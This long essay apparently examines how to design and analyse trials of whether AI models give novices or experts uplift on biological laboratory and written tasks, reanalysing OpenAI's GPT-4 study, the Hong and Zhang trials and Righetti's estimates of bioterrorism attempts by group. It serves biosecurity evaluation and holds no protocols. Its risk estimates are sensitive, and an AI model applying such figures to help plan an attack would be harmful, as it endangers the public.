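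Setting the right task difficulty in advance is hard. Based on pilot simulations, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet-only arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core sequence of laboratory tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. Only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, which left almost no data for estimating a moderator's effect. Hong and colleagues tested moderators only on cell culture, which 95 people completed.

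Recording intermediate steps helps when too few participants finish a task to compare groups on completion alone. Hong and colleagues divided four tasks into 22 monitored steps, and the AI arm had higher completion rates at 21 of them. Researchers could test whether AI's effect on how far participants get differs between novices and experts. They should also pilot the tasks with both groups, since a task that is the right difficulty for one may be too hard or too easy for the other.

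### Designing a trial to answer the question

A trial measuring the interaction should first divide participants into subgroups with similar skills, called strata. With two levels each of domain expertise and search skill, the four strata are expert strong searchers, expert weak searchers, novice strong searchers and novice weak searchers. Researchers then randomly assign half of each stratum to each arm. Randomising everyone together might, by chance, put most of the expert strong searchers in one arm. Hong and colleagues did stratify, but by whether people attended in the morning or the afternoon, to make sure there was enough laboratory space.

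Every stratum should have the same model, tasks, time limit and supervision. In OpenAI's study, b3 combines the effect of being an expert with the effect of using a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse. Repeating that design with 712 people would estimate the combined effect precisely but would not separate the two.

Models can also change during a trial. Claude Opus 4 became available to participants halfway through data collection in the study by Zhang and colleagues, and GPT-5 arrived during the trial by Hong and colleagues. Such changes would matter more in a comparison of groups if researchers tested novices in spring and experts in autumn, because the experts would have better models. Testing all groups over the same period avoids this problem.

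The strata are useful for assigning people to arms, but the analysis should use the original skill scores. The regression stays the same except that a continuous score replaces the 0 or 1 for *expert*, and b3 becomes the change in uplift for each extra point of skill. If skill follows a bell curve and uplift changes steadily with it, splitting people at the median loses about 36% of the information about the interaction, and the trial would need about 57% more participants to compensate.

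If people with moderate skill gain most from AI, fitting a straight line between skill and benefit would miss that peak. Researchers who expect such a peak can add a term for the square of the skill score, and they need to recruit people with moderate skill. If the relationship is a straight line, participants with very low or very high skill are the most informative, so a trial that recruits only novices loses power. *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, from the MRC CBU, a British brain research unit, likewise notes that restricting the range of a variable reduces the power to detect its interactions.

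The analysis should include both domain expertise and search skill, because people who have one may tend to have the other. If the two scores correlate at 0.5, separating their effects on uplift takes about a third more participants than estimating either alone.

Other design choices reduce the number of participants needed. A pre-test that predicts trial scores lets the regression account for some of the differences between people. If pre-test and trial scores have a correlation of 0.7, the unexplained variance and the required sample both fall by about half. Researchers can also test each person both with and without AI, as Zhang and colleagues did with ten people who alternated between conditions from task to task. This removes stable differences between people from the comparison. But participants may use what they learned from the AI in later tasks without it, and ten people are too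 few to show how uplift varies with skill, however many questions each one answers.

Before the trial starts, researchers should publicly register one or two interaction tests, specifying the skill measure, outcome and scale for each. If they test ten independent moderators at the 5% level and none has a real effect, they have a 40% chance of at least one significant result. Gelman warns especially against turning to interactions to rescue a study that did not find the expected main effect. Hong and colleagues specified most of their moderators before anyone analysing the data knew which arm participants were in, but added the analyses of AI and YouTube use later.

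The test should be two-sided, so that it can detect a larger gain in either group. OpenAI and Hong and colleagues both used one-sided tests for uplift, because they were looking for evidence that AI helps. The difference between groups has no such obvious direction to test. OpenAI also argues that missing a real risk may be much worse than raising a false alarm, but that doesn't settle the direction here, because wrongly concluding that one group gains more could draw attention away from the other. It is therefore more useful to report the whole interval, and to state in advance how large a difference would change a decision.

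### Partial pooling

Researchers with too few participants seem to have two choices. They can assume that AI helps everyone equally and report one uplift, or they can estimate each group's uplift separately and accept very noisy results. Bayesian partial pooling is a compromise that pulls each group's estimate towards the average, and pulls harder when the estimate is uncertain. In a simple version with equally precise estimates:

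adjusted uplift = *w* × group's own estimate + (1 − *w*) × average uplift

*w* = *t*² ÷ (*t*² + standard error²)

Here *t* is the standard deviation of the true uplifts across groups. If *t* is zero, *w* is zero and every group's estimate becomes the average. If *t* is very large, *w* is close to 1 and each group's estimate barely changes. The table applies this to OpenAI's figures, again assuming that *s* is 1.5.

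| Assumed *t* | Expert uplift | Student uplift | Difference | Probability that experts gained more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one uplift for everyone) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 | Assumed equal |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 83% |
| Unlimited (separate estimates) | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 85% |

The results lean towards a larger gain for the experts but are far from certain. Reporting them this way is more informative than calling them "not significant". They don't give the probability that expertise itself increases uplift, because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4.

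The method's weakness is that two groups provide very little information about *t*, so the estimated difference depends heavily on what the researchers assume. They should justify their assumptions and show the results under several alternatives. Eight or ten groups, such as biologists from different specialisms, provide much more information about how much the groups differ. The rule of 16 does not generally apply to such estimates, as Gelman notes in a 2023 post, because they combine the data with assumptions about the likely size of the differences.

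Hong and colleagues used partial pooling across their five tasks. On the core sequence, the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the model's estimate of this ratio was 1.32, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimate was higher because the AI arm did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and pooling adjusted the core sequence result, which was based on only nine successes, to reflect this. The model also accounted for differences in skill between participants, but it did not estimate whether AI helped more skilled participants by a different amount. That would require a term for the interaction between AI and measured skill.

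## What a pooled result can hide

Many trials report a single pooled estimate. That figure is a weighted average, and the weights come from recruitment. OpenAI studied equal numbers of PhD biologists and students, so the pooled gain in accuracy in its 2024 study works out as:

0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.565 points

For a population that is 90% students, the same results give:

0.1 × 0.88 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.313 points

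The average falls by almost half even though neither group's gain has changed. Redoing this calculation for another population requires both subgroup estimates, not just the 0.565. *Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) recommends this kind of reweighting when researchers apply a result to new people. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as assumed earlier, the 95% interval for the reweighted figure runs from −0.44 to 1.07. This is wider than the interval for the equal mix because the reweighted figure relies mostly on the 50 students. The reweighting also assumes that experts keep the research version of GPT-4 and students the standard one.

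In a real trial, each group's weight in the pooled result often reflects how easy its members were to recruit. Paskov and colleagues found that the uplift studies they discussed recruited mostly through partner organisations, social media and targeted outreach. Participants recruited this way may differ from the population a decision concerns, and users' skills also change as the technology spreads.

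RAND's early study of teams suggests that the choice of participants can matter a lot. Partway through, the researchers added a team with a lot of experience with language models, and its average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. According to Walsh, they concluded that a team's make-up seemed to account for more of the variation in scores than access to a model did. But this was only one team, and its high score doesn't show a high uplift, because measuring uplift would require a similar team without a model.

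### The same average from different effects

Suppose AI raises one group's scores by 1.2 points and lowers the scores of an equally large group by 0.4. The pooled estimate is a gain of 0.4, which matches neither group's average change. A safety team that read it as a mild benefit for everyone would underestimate the first group's gain by two thirds and miss the second group's loss. Such a loss could well happen if, for example, good searchers give up correct answers because a chatbot disagrees.

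An average can also hide a large benefit to a few people. Suppose everyone would score 40 on a 100-point test without AI, and success requires 80. If AI raises the average by 10 points, everyone may have gained 10, in which case nobody succeeds. But one person in five may instead have gained 50 and the rest nothing, in which case a fifth of the participants succeed with a score of 90. OpenAI's count of people who scored at least 8 out of 10 was a sensible response to this problem, since it shows how many people scored near the top of the scale, regardless of the average.

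Gelman and his co-authors give the example of a doctor who was planning a trial of a coronavirus drug and expected it to raise survival by 25 percentage points. Suppose 30% of patients survive without the drug and 55% with it. The simplest explanation is that, of 1,000 patients, 300 would live either way, 450 would die either way, and the drug saves 250. No patient gets a 25-point benefit. The same survival rates could also mean that the drug saves 350 people and kills 100.

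The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues has the same ambiguity. In the internet-only arm, 6.6% of participants completed the core tasks, compared with 5.2% in the AI arm. Even if those rates were exact, they would be consistent with AI access causing 1.4% of people to fail and affecting nobody else. They would also be consistent with AI access enabling 5.2% of people to succeed and causing all of the 6.6% who would have succeeded without it to fail. Each participant was in only one arm, so nobody can observe what the same person would have done in the other.

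Comparing the spread of scores in the two arms can help show whether some people gained more than others. If AI adds the same number of points to everyone, the standard deviation is the same in both arms. If one person in five gains 50 points and the others gain nothing, the gains have a standard deviation of 20. Suppose these gains are unrelated to people's starting scores, and the internet-only arm has a standard deviation of 15. The AI arm will then have a standard deviation of √(15² + 20²), or 25. If the weakest participants gain most, the spread may shrink instead. A clear difference in spread shows that people gained unequally, but similar spreads don't prove that everyone gained the same amount. Trials can easily report both standard deviations.

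### What splitting costs

Reporting results separately for each kind of participant avoids this problem, but each estimate is less precise because it uses fewer people. In a hypothetical trial, eight groups of biologists from different specialisms each gain 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.5 for each group. Every group's 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 1.5, so none of them establishes a benefit. The pooled estimate is also 0.5, but its interval runs from 0.15 to 0.85, which does establish one. A researcher who looked only at the subgroups would wrongly report that AI had failed to help any of them.

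Splitting results by subgroup also produces false positives. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* (Bath, Howard and Hacke, 2025) describes five pairs of trials. In each pair, the first trial found no significant benefit overall but an apparent benefit in one type of patient, and the second recruited only patients of that type. Four of the second trials found no significant benefit. The fifth stopped early, and its results were never published.

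One of the five treatments was glyceryl trinitrate, which lowers blood pressure. Among 4,011 patients it made no significant difference overall. Among the 271 who joined the trial within six hours of their stroke, it roughly halved the odds of a poor outcome (p = 0.004). Animal studies and a small pilot trial also suggested a benefit. But the researchers had examined 15 subgroups, and 15 independent tests have about a 54% chance of producing at least one false positive. In the follow-up trial of 1,149 patients, those who got the drug did slightly but not significantly worse.

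Real differences between subgroups are also easy to miss. *Cumulative subgroup analysis to reduce waste in clinical research for individualised medicine* simulated trials in which one patient characteristic changed the effect of treatment and three others did not. Even with 600 patients in each arm, the trials detected the real difference only 12.6% of the time, and they found at least one false difference about 14% of the time. A significant subgroup result from such a trial would therefore be weak evidence that the difference was real.

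Many researchers also report results for subgroups without testing whether the effect differs between them. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, cites a survey in which 35 of 50 trial reports included subgroup analyses, but only 42% of those 35 tested for such a difference (a test of interaction).

### Marcus's reanalysis of OpenAI's results

The dispute over OpenAI's study is a good example of both problems. Marcus argues that OpenAI's correction for multiple testing hid an overall effect.

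Marcus's main argument is that researchers need the correction when they run many unrelated tests with no particular hypothesis and report whichever one comes out positive. OpenAI's study had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate. Marcus says a single test of overall accuracy would have answered it, with no correction needed. In his view, OpenAI's mistake was the reverse of p-hacking, which means running tests until one is significant.

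OpenAI ran a separate test for each outcome, task and group, 50 in all. It partly concedes Marcus's point in a footnote, noting that the difference in total accuracy was significant without the correction for multiple comparisons.

Separate tests of each task can miss an effect that a test of the average detects. Suppose experts' scores on each task have a standard deviation of 2.5, and scores on different tasks have a correlation of 0.2. Each expert's average over five tasks then has a standard deviation of 1.5. If GPT-4 adds 0.88 points on every task, a typical one-sided test of a single task gives a p-value of about 0.11, while a test of the average gives about 0.02. The average could therefore show a statistically significant effect when no single task does, even if the single-task tests aren't corrected for multiple comparisons.

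Marcus is right, then, that OpenAI's tests were badly suited to the question of whether GPT-4 helped overall. It is less clear whether a test of total accuracy needs correction. The experts' gain had a p-value of 0.02, which would be statistically significant if accuracy were the only outcome that mattered, even after a correction for testing two groups. It would not be significant if all five outcomes had equal standing, because five outcomes in two groups make ten tests and lower the threshold to 0.005. A published analysis plan could have settled this in advance, and Marcus sensibly asks for a single preregistered test in any follow-up.

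The footnote also doesn't specify whose accuracy it describes. The students' gain of 0.25 points would be significant only if scores had a standard deviation below about 0.5, but OpenAI's other results imply a larger one. The footnote therefore almost certainly describes the experts or both groups combined. The experts contribute 0.44 of the combined gain of 0.565 points, so a significant pooled result would not show that students benefited.

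Marcus also quotes a colleague who expected a more sophisticated analysis to find a "massively significant" effect, because nine of the ten comparisons (five tasks in two groups) went the same way. Neither of them had run that analysis. Ten independent coin flips would give nine or more heads about 1% of the time, but these comparisons were not independent, because the same 50 experts and the same 50 students attempted all five tasks.

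His comparison of the experts' high scores with five coin flips has the same flaw. The table shows how the chance of the AI arm leading on all five tasks rises above 1 in 32 (3%) if people who do well on one task tend to do well on the others. It assumes that GPT-4 has no effect and that ties never occur. Ties are fairly likely when few people score so highly, and would lower all the figures.

| Correlation between scores on different tasks | Chance that the AI arm leads on all five |
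|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 1 | 50% |

A better test counts each person once, by totalling the tasks they did well on, out of five, and comparing the totals between arms. In OpenAI's appendix, which reports this test, the experts' totals were higher with GPT-4. OpenAI describes the effect as moderately large, but it was not significant. This is weaker evidence than five coin flips landing the same way, though it still leans towards a benefit.

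Marcus's weakest argument is the fourfold increase in success on the formulation task, from one expert in 25 to four in 25. If GPT-4 had no effect, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 17% of the time (one-sided Fisher's exact test). An approximate 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.5 to 33, so GPT-4 could have halved the success rate or multiplied it many times over. Marcus also picked this task out of five because its result was striking. If the tasks were independent and GPT-4 had no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one result this favourable could be as high as 60%.

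The study gives some evidence that the research version of GPT-4 made experts more accurate, and OpenAI's phrase "not statistically significant" understates that evidence. The study gives very little evidence about students.

### Averaging over tasks and averaging over people

Marcus's case for a single test mixes two kinds of pooling. Averaging over tasks combines one person's five scores into a more reliable measure of how well she did. The experts' 0.88 and the students' 0.25 are averages of this kind, and they keep the two groups separate. Averaging over people combines the groups into a single 0.565, and only this step hides any difference between biologists and students.

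Averaging over tasks can also hide a large gain on a single task. If GPT-4 had added 4.4 points on one task and nothing on the other four, the experts' average gain would still have been 0.88. The gain on that one task would matter a great deal if it was the step that usually stops people.

A trial about expertise should therefore average over tasks before comparing the groups. Averaging reduces noise, and running one interaction test instead of five leaves fewer chances for a false positive. Researchers can still publish descriptive results for each task without treating each one as a finding.

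### Which group matters more for risk

Even with a precise estimate for each group, people would still disagree about which one deserves more attention. Some focus on novices because there are so many of them, while others focus on experts because experts start much closer to dangerous capability.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives rough figures for both sides of this argument. The first three rows of the table are Righetti's estimates of the number of people with enough money to attempt an attack, the share who could do the necessary laboratory work without further help from AI, and how many would try in a given year. The other rows are products of these estimates and ignore obstacles outside the laboratory.

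| | Biology PhDs | Other science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to do the laboratory work | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attempts by able people per 1,000 years | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Extra attempts if AI raises the share able by 10 percentage points | 4.5 | 60 | 200 |
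| Extra attempts if AI doubles the share able | 9 | 6 | 2 |

On these figures, PhD biologists account for just over half of the attempts by able people today, though they are fewer than one in a thousand of the total. Their share is larger in Righetti's full model, which includes the other obstacles. In that model, the yearly chance of an attack is 0.35% for biology PhDs, 0.1% for the graduates and 0.05% for everyone else.

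The last two rows show why the argument is hard to settle. Novices add far more risk than experts if AI makes an extra 10% of every group able to do the work, but experts add the most if it doubles every group's success rate. The disagreement is therefore partly about which groups AI helps and by how much, which a test of interaction is meant to determine.

An equal rise of 10 points in every group is unlikely, because complete beginners have more to learn than graduates do. Persistence also limits novices. Righetti estimates that only about 8% of people who would put in at least a month of effort would continue for a year. If AI helped only that 8%, a 50-point rise in their success rate would raise the whole group's rate by four points. A trial that pays everyone to attend for the same number of weeks would not show the effect of people giving up.

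There are reasons to worry about experts besides their current skill. Marcus notes that a single malicious expert who gets past the last obstacle could be enough for a catastrophe. Righetti assumes experts are more likely to intend an attack because they are more aware that such attacks are possible and more likely to expect success. He mentions Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher the FBI suspected of the 2001 anthrax attacks. Experts might also cause more harm per attack, although Righetti's model assumes the same damage for every group. In his later post for METR, he treats AI help for expert teams working on new designs as a separate threat that a trial with novices does not directly test.

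Another reason to study experts is that a rise in their uplift would give an earlier warning if they learn to use a new model's abilities before novices do. This assumes that knowledge makes AI more useful. If AI mainly replaces knowledge, novices may show the larger gain first. A trial could also find little uplift in a group of experts that poses a serious risk, because its members can already do the work without AI.

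A pooled average can't show whether novices or experts gained more. If the gains in OpenAI's trial had been reversed, with students gaining 0.88 points and experts 0.25, the pooled estimate would still have been 0.565, although the two results would support opposite priorities. Recruiting a representative sample of the public wouldn't solve this, because groups differ in intent as well as in size. For gains in percentage points, Righetti's figures imply weights of about 2% for biology PhDs, 23% for the other graduates and 76% for everyone else. No trial has a mix like that, and the weights are very uncertain. Righetti's range for the PhDs' rate of intent runs from 0.03 to 3 per million.

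Righetti also had to guess the experts' uplift. One of his scenarios begins with a hypothetical trial in which AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who complete the laboratory work by 10 percentage points. The trial includes no PhD biologists, so he assumes AI would double their success rate, from 20% to 40%. The number of people able to carry out an attack then rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most of the newly able people belong to groups he considers less likely to try.

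## Trials with novices

Researchers have more data on novices than on any other group, and most of it comes from two studies published in February 2026. Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory trial, and Zhang and colleagues tested novices on written and computer tasks. Neither study gave AI to trained biologists, so they can't show whether novices gain more than experts. Both show how uplift varies between tasks, and the laboratory trial also tested whether some novices gained more than others.

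### The laboratory trial

The 153 participants attempted five tasks over eight weeks. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and producing a harmless virus.

| Share of participants who succeeded | Internet-only arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% |
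| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| Measuring genetic material | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the main outcome. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, so few people completed all three core tasks that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Biology specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, so both the difficulty of the work and the lack of a clear benefit surprised them.

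Cell culture gave the best evidence of uplift, though the difference between the arms was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without it (p = 0.025). On average, the AI arm also succeeded about six days sooner.

The participants' conversations with the models help explain why the results for cell culture and cloning differed so much. Hong and colleagues found that participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI arm submitted its first requests for cloning materials sooner than the internet-only arm, but was no quicker to request the correct ones.

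Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed these transcripts in November for the research group SecureBio and RAND. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. The reanalysis suggests that tacit knowledge, the practical know-how gained by doing laboratory work, was not the only barrier, though many people had blamed it for the weak result. The paper's chart also shows more accurate advice from 2026 models than from mid-2025 models. Novices might therefore do better at cloning with a current model, but the chart doesn't measure what people achieve with the advice.

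### Did some novices gain more than others?

Hong and colleagues tested whether four characteristics changed how much AI helped with cell culture. The odds of success at this task were 53 to 24 with AI and 42 to 34 without it, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.79. The last two columns below apply each ratio of odds ratios to that figure, on the assumption that it holds for an average participant.

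| Characteristic | Ratio of odds ratios per standard deviation (95% interval) | AI odds ratio, one standard deviation below average | AI odds ratio, one standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology experience | 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| AI experience | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| YouTube searches | 0.66 (0.27 to 1.65) | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Non-verbal reasoning | 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) | 1.9 | 1.7 |

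Taken at face value, the first row means that AI helped the least experienced participants most. AI would raise the success rate of someone one standard deviation below average in experience from about 50% to 73%, and that of someone one standard deviation above average from about 60% to 64%. The less experienced person would then be more likely to succeed than the more experienced one, which is hard to believe and suggests that chance has exaggerated the pattern.

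The interval is consistent with very different conclusions. At its lower end, the AI odds ratio would be 5.3 for the less experienced person and 0.6 for the more experienced one, so AI would make the more experienced person do worse. At its upper end, the odds ratios would be 1.3 for the less experienced person and 2.4 for the more experienced one, so experience would increase the benefit of AI. A ratio of 1, meaning that experience makes no difference to the effect of AI, is well inside the interval.

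All four estimates are below 1, but this is weak evidence that AI helps weaker participants more. If none of the characteristics mattered, four independent estimates would fall on the same side of 1 about one time in eight. These four were not independent, because they came from largely the same people attempting the same task.

People who reported more AI experience were somewhat more likely to succeed in the internet-only arm, where they could not use AI, and somewhat less likely to succeed in the AI arm. This is the opposite of what we would expect, since skill at using AI should increase the uplift. Neither relationship was significant, so chance could explain both, or reported experience may be a poor measure of skill.

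How much participants used the models did not predict success either. For each extra standard deviation of tokens per session, the odds of success at cell culture were 1.39 times as high, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. The number of images participants uploaded was almost unrelated to success. These comparisons cannot show what effect more use would have had, because participants in the AI arm chose how much to use the models.

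### Why these tests say little about expertise

The trial was large enough to reliably detect only a very strong moderator. Judging by the interval for biology experience, it had an 80% chance of a significant result only if each standard deviation of experience cut the AI odds ratio by about 63% or multiplied it by about 2.7. If the true effect were a 32% cut (a ratio of 0.68), a trial would need roughly 1,000 participants for the same chance. In the post for METR, Righetti puts the cost of the 153-person trial at $1.9 million. Most of that was fixed, so a larger trial would cost less per person, and he considers skilled staff harder to find than money.

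A bigger trial with the same entry rules would still include few people with much experience. A participant one standard deviation below average has no experience, and a participant one standard deviation above average scores only about 9 out of 30 for experience.

A straight-line trend among beginners is clearly not a sound basis for predicting how AI affects experts. An experienced biologist who scored 25 would be more than four standard deviations above average. If the AI odds ratio kept falling by a third with each standard deviation, hers would be about 0.3, which implies, absurdly, that AI would cut her odds of growing cells by two thirds. No trial has tested this prediction.

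Within this narrow range, experience barely predicted success. The odds of success at cell culture rose by 2% per standard deviation of experience, with an interval from a 28% fall to a 43% rise. Reasoning scores predicted success much better. Since experience did so little to distinguish the participants who succeeded from those who failed, it is unlikely to show who benefits from AI.

The trial looked for an effect of domain expertise on cell culture, the task on which the models' instructions were most usable. Participants therefore had less need to catch mistakes, which is one of the main ways expertise might help. Expertise could matter more for cloning, where an experienced biologist might have noticed that the model had chosen the wrong materials, but only 26 people succeeded at cloning, too few for a useful test.

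The other measures are weaker because they were taken late. The background surveys took place at the fifth session, after the AI arm had used the models for several days, which could have changed how people judged their earlier experience with AI. The reasoning test came at the end, and 26 people did not take it. If most of them had left early, the result applies only to people who stayed.

The number of YouTube searches was the closest thing the trial had to a measure of search behaviour, and participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to learn from text. In the internet-only arm, the odds of success were 1.62 times as high for each additional standard deviation of YouTube searches (interval 0.99 to 2.67), compared with 1.08 times in the AI arm (0.52 to 2.30). This is consistent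 with AI replacing some of the benefit of searching.

But the researchers counted these searches during the trial, after AI had begun to change how people searched. The counts also partly reflect attendance. Of the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions, four succeeded at cell culture, compared with 91 of the other 128. People who stopped coming also stopped searching, so frequent searchers could appear more successful even if searching didn't help them.

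### Written and computer tasks

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger uplift on work that needed no laboratory. Their 57 novices attempted eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Average accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI, about three and a half times as high. The study describes its headline figure of 4.16 as how many times more accurate the AI users were, but the figure is an odds ratio.

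Both trials used mid-2025 models and people with little biological training, so the type of task probably accounts for much of the difference between their results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, similarly suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The cloning transcripts complicate that explanation, because choosing DNA fragments is a digital problem and the models often got it wrong.

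The written tasks also show what limited novices who had only the web. Participants recorded their best answer every 30 minutes. On most sets of problems, answers improved over time in the AI arm, but extra hours of searching hardly changed them in the internet-only arm. After a question about human pathogens, one internet-only participant wrote that the available sources were far too complex to understand and that a model could have simplified them. That participant's main difficulty was a lack of domain expertise, not a failure to find sources.

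Novices with AI were still poor at knowing when they were right. When they reported complete confidence, they scored about 45% on average, compared with about 35% for equally confident people in the internet-only arm. Zhang and colleagues also found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This makes sense if the model is usually better than the user, because a novice who overrules it will then replace a right answer with a wrong one more often than the reverse. Experts who disagree with the model should be right more often than novices who do.

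Comparing the study's two groups of novices can't show whether background affects uplift, because the groups also did different tasks. Ten people from mostly non-scientific fields answered the written questions, and 47 with science or engineering backgrounds and programming experience did the long computer tasks. The designs differed too, since the ten people alternated between having AI and not having it, while each of the 47 stayed in one arm.

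The group labels are also imprecise. The "non-STEM" group, which supposedly had no background in science or technology, included a computer science student and someone specialising in neuroscience within a psychology master's. Results varied widely across the computer tasks. AI raised the average score on one from 17% to 78%, while on another everyone in both arms scored zero, a floor effect that would hide any difference between participants.

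### Novices with AI against experts without it

Experts using only the internet beat novices with AI on just one of the four sets of problems with expert scores, a test of molecular biology methods, by 32.5% to 25.3%. The table gives the scores for two of the other sets. Its last column shows the score experts would have needed with AI to gain as many points as the novices.

| | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only | Experts with AI, if they gained as much |
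|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| Practical work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 61.9% |

No expert used AI, so experts' scores with AI could be higher or lower than those in the last column. The study's comparison of experts with novices who used AI is also uneven, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and novices had up to an hour and a half. With more time, the experts might have kept their lead over novices with AI. This difference does not affect the novices' uplift, because both novice arms had the same time limit.

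The model described earlier, in which a person succeeds either by searching or by recognising a correct answer from the AI, can give a rough estimate of the missing result. On the human pathogens test, models working alone averaged 41.1%, almost the same as the novices who used them. The novices gained 31 points, about what they would have gained by copying an average model's answers.

Suppose an expert would succeed 31% of the time by searching and gets a correct answer from the AI 41.1% of the time. If she accepts 90% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones, her uplift is:

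(0.69 × 0.411 × 0.9) − (0.31 × 0.589 × 0.1) = 0.237

The expert would gain about 24 points from AI and score about 55%. She would then score higher than novices with AI, but they would gain more, at 31 points. Perfect judgement would increase her gain only to 28 points.

Like the earlier examples, this calculation assumes that the model's successes are unrelated to the expert's. It also assumes that experts and novices get equally good answers from the model. If experts asked better questions and this raised the model's accuracy from 41% to 52% for them, the expert who checks would gain as much as the novices did. So whether novices or experts benefit more on this test could depend on how much an expert's questions improve the answers, which the study did not measure.

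### When novices already had the key paper

The eighth set of problems, a long computer-based virology task, was the only one on which AI gave novices no advantage. They averaged 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without it, not a significant difference. The researchers had given everyone the published paper the task was based on and time to read it.

Zhang and colleagues think this explains the result, because participants no longer had to find the right source, only interpret it. If so, much of the uplift on other tasks may come from AI doing the searching. Good searchers should then gain less from AI, because they could often find the right source themselves.

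Some evidence supports this explanation. People in the internet-only arm scored far higher on this problem than on most of the others, as one would expect if the paper contained much of what they needed. One of them wrote afterwards that a model seemed less necessary than on other tasks because there was little information to retrieve. The type of participant is unlikely to be the reason, because people from the same group gained a lot from AI on two of the three other computer tasks.

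The task had several flaws, though, and some could have hidden a real benefit:

- Only about 15 people attempted it. If they were split evenly and scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 (an assumption), the 95% interval would run from 27 points worse with AI to 18 points better. That rules out a gain as large as the 61 points on the best computer task, but not a moderate one.
- Some models refused to help. When the researchers tested four models on this task without a human user, two refused most or all of the requests. Refusals would also have made AI less useful to participants, whether or not they had the paper.
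- The researchers did not give the paper to the models. Participants who did not supply it themselves may have received answers based on other sources, and advice that conflicted with the paper could have lowered their scores.

The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for human participants, so they graded the last part on fewer criteria. This makes it unfair to compare people with models working alone, but it matters less than the other three flaws because both arms received the same instructions.

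The arms scored the same on the first part of the task, the AI arm did better on the fourth, and the internet-only arm did better on the second, third and fifth. The trial had too few people to tell whether these differences were random variation around no effect or whether AI helped with one kind of work and hindered others.

The researchers' explanation is plausible, but a fair test would need some participants to attempt the task without the paper. Researchers could randomly assign access to both the paper and the AI, creating four groups. If AI mainly replaces searching, it should help people without the paper much more than people with it. Researchers cannot randomly assign search skill, but measuring it beforehand would show whether, among people without the paper, good searchers gained less from AI than poor searchers did.

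### Smaller trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, five with OpenAI's o1 model and the internet and five with the internet alone. Three people with AI and one without it succeeded at the first attempt. If AI had no effect, a split at least this favourable to AI would occur about 26% of the time.

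The results after a second attempt are unclear. The paper reports that four people in the AI arm and three in the internet-only arm had succeeded by then, but it describes only one additional success in the internet-only arm, which would bring that arm's total to two. Biologists also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates do not show what novices can do by themselves.

The pilot is more useful as evidence about errors. An earlier version of the study used a model that could respond by voice and video, and its instructions often included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. Anyone can spot that mistake by looking at the machine, but a novice has no comparable way to notice that a model has recommended the wrong material, as happened in the cloning task. Domain expertise should therefore matter most when someone without training can't detect the error.

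Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal significance tests make little sense for uplift studies, partly because people vary so much in aptitude and motivation. They recommend observing in detail how AI helps or fails. Such observation can suggest why one person benefits and another does not, but ten people are too few to show whether an observed difference is typical. The variation between people is also a reason to measure aptitude and run larger trials.

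Anthropic's trials with novices tested planning instead of laboratory work. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company ran them before releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 and found a notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons. This result contributed to the stricter safeguards on Opus 4. Even the best plan in the 2025 trials contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Zhang and colleagues call earlier uplift studies extremely small, with 8 to 10 participants in one example. Groups of that size can reveal a large average effect but are too small to show how it varies with skill.

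### Novice trials since mid-2026

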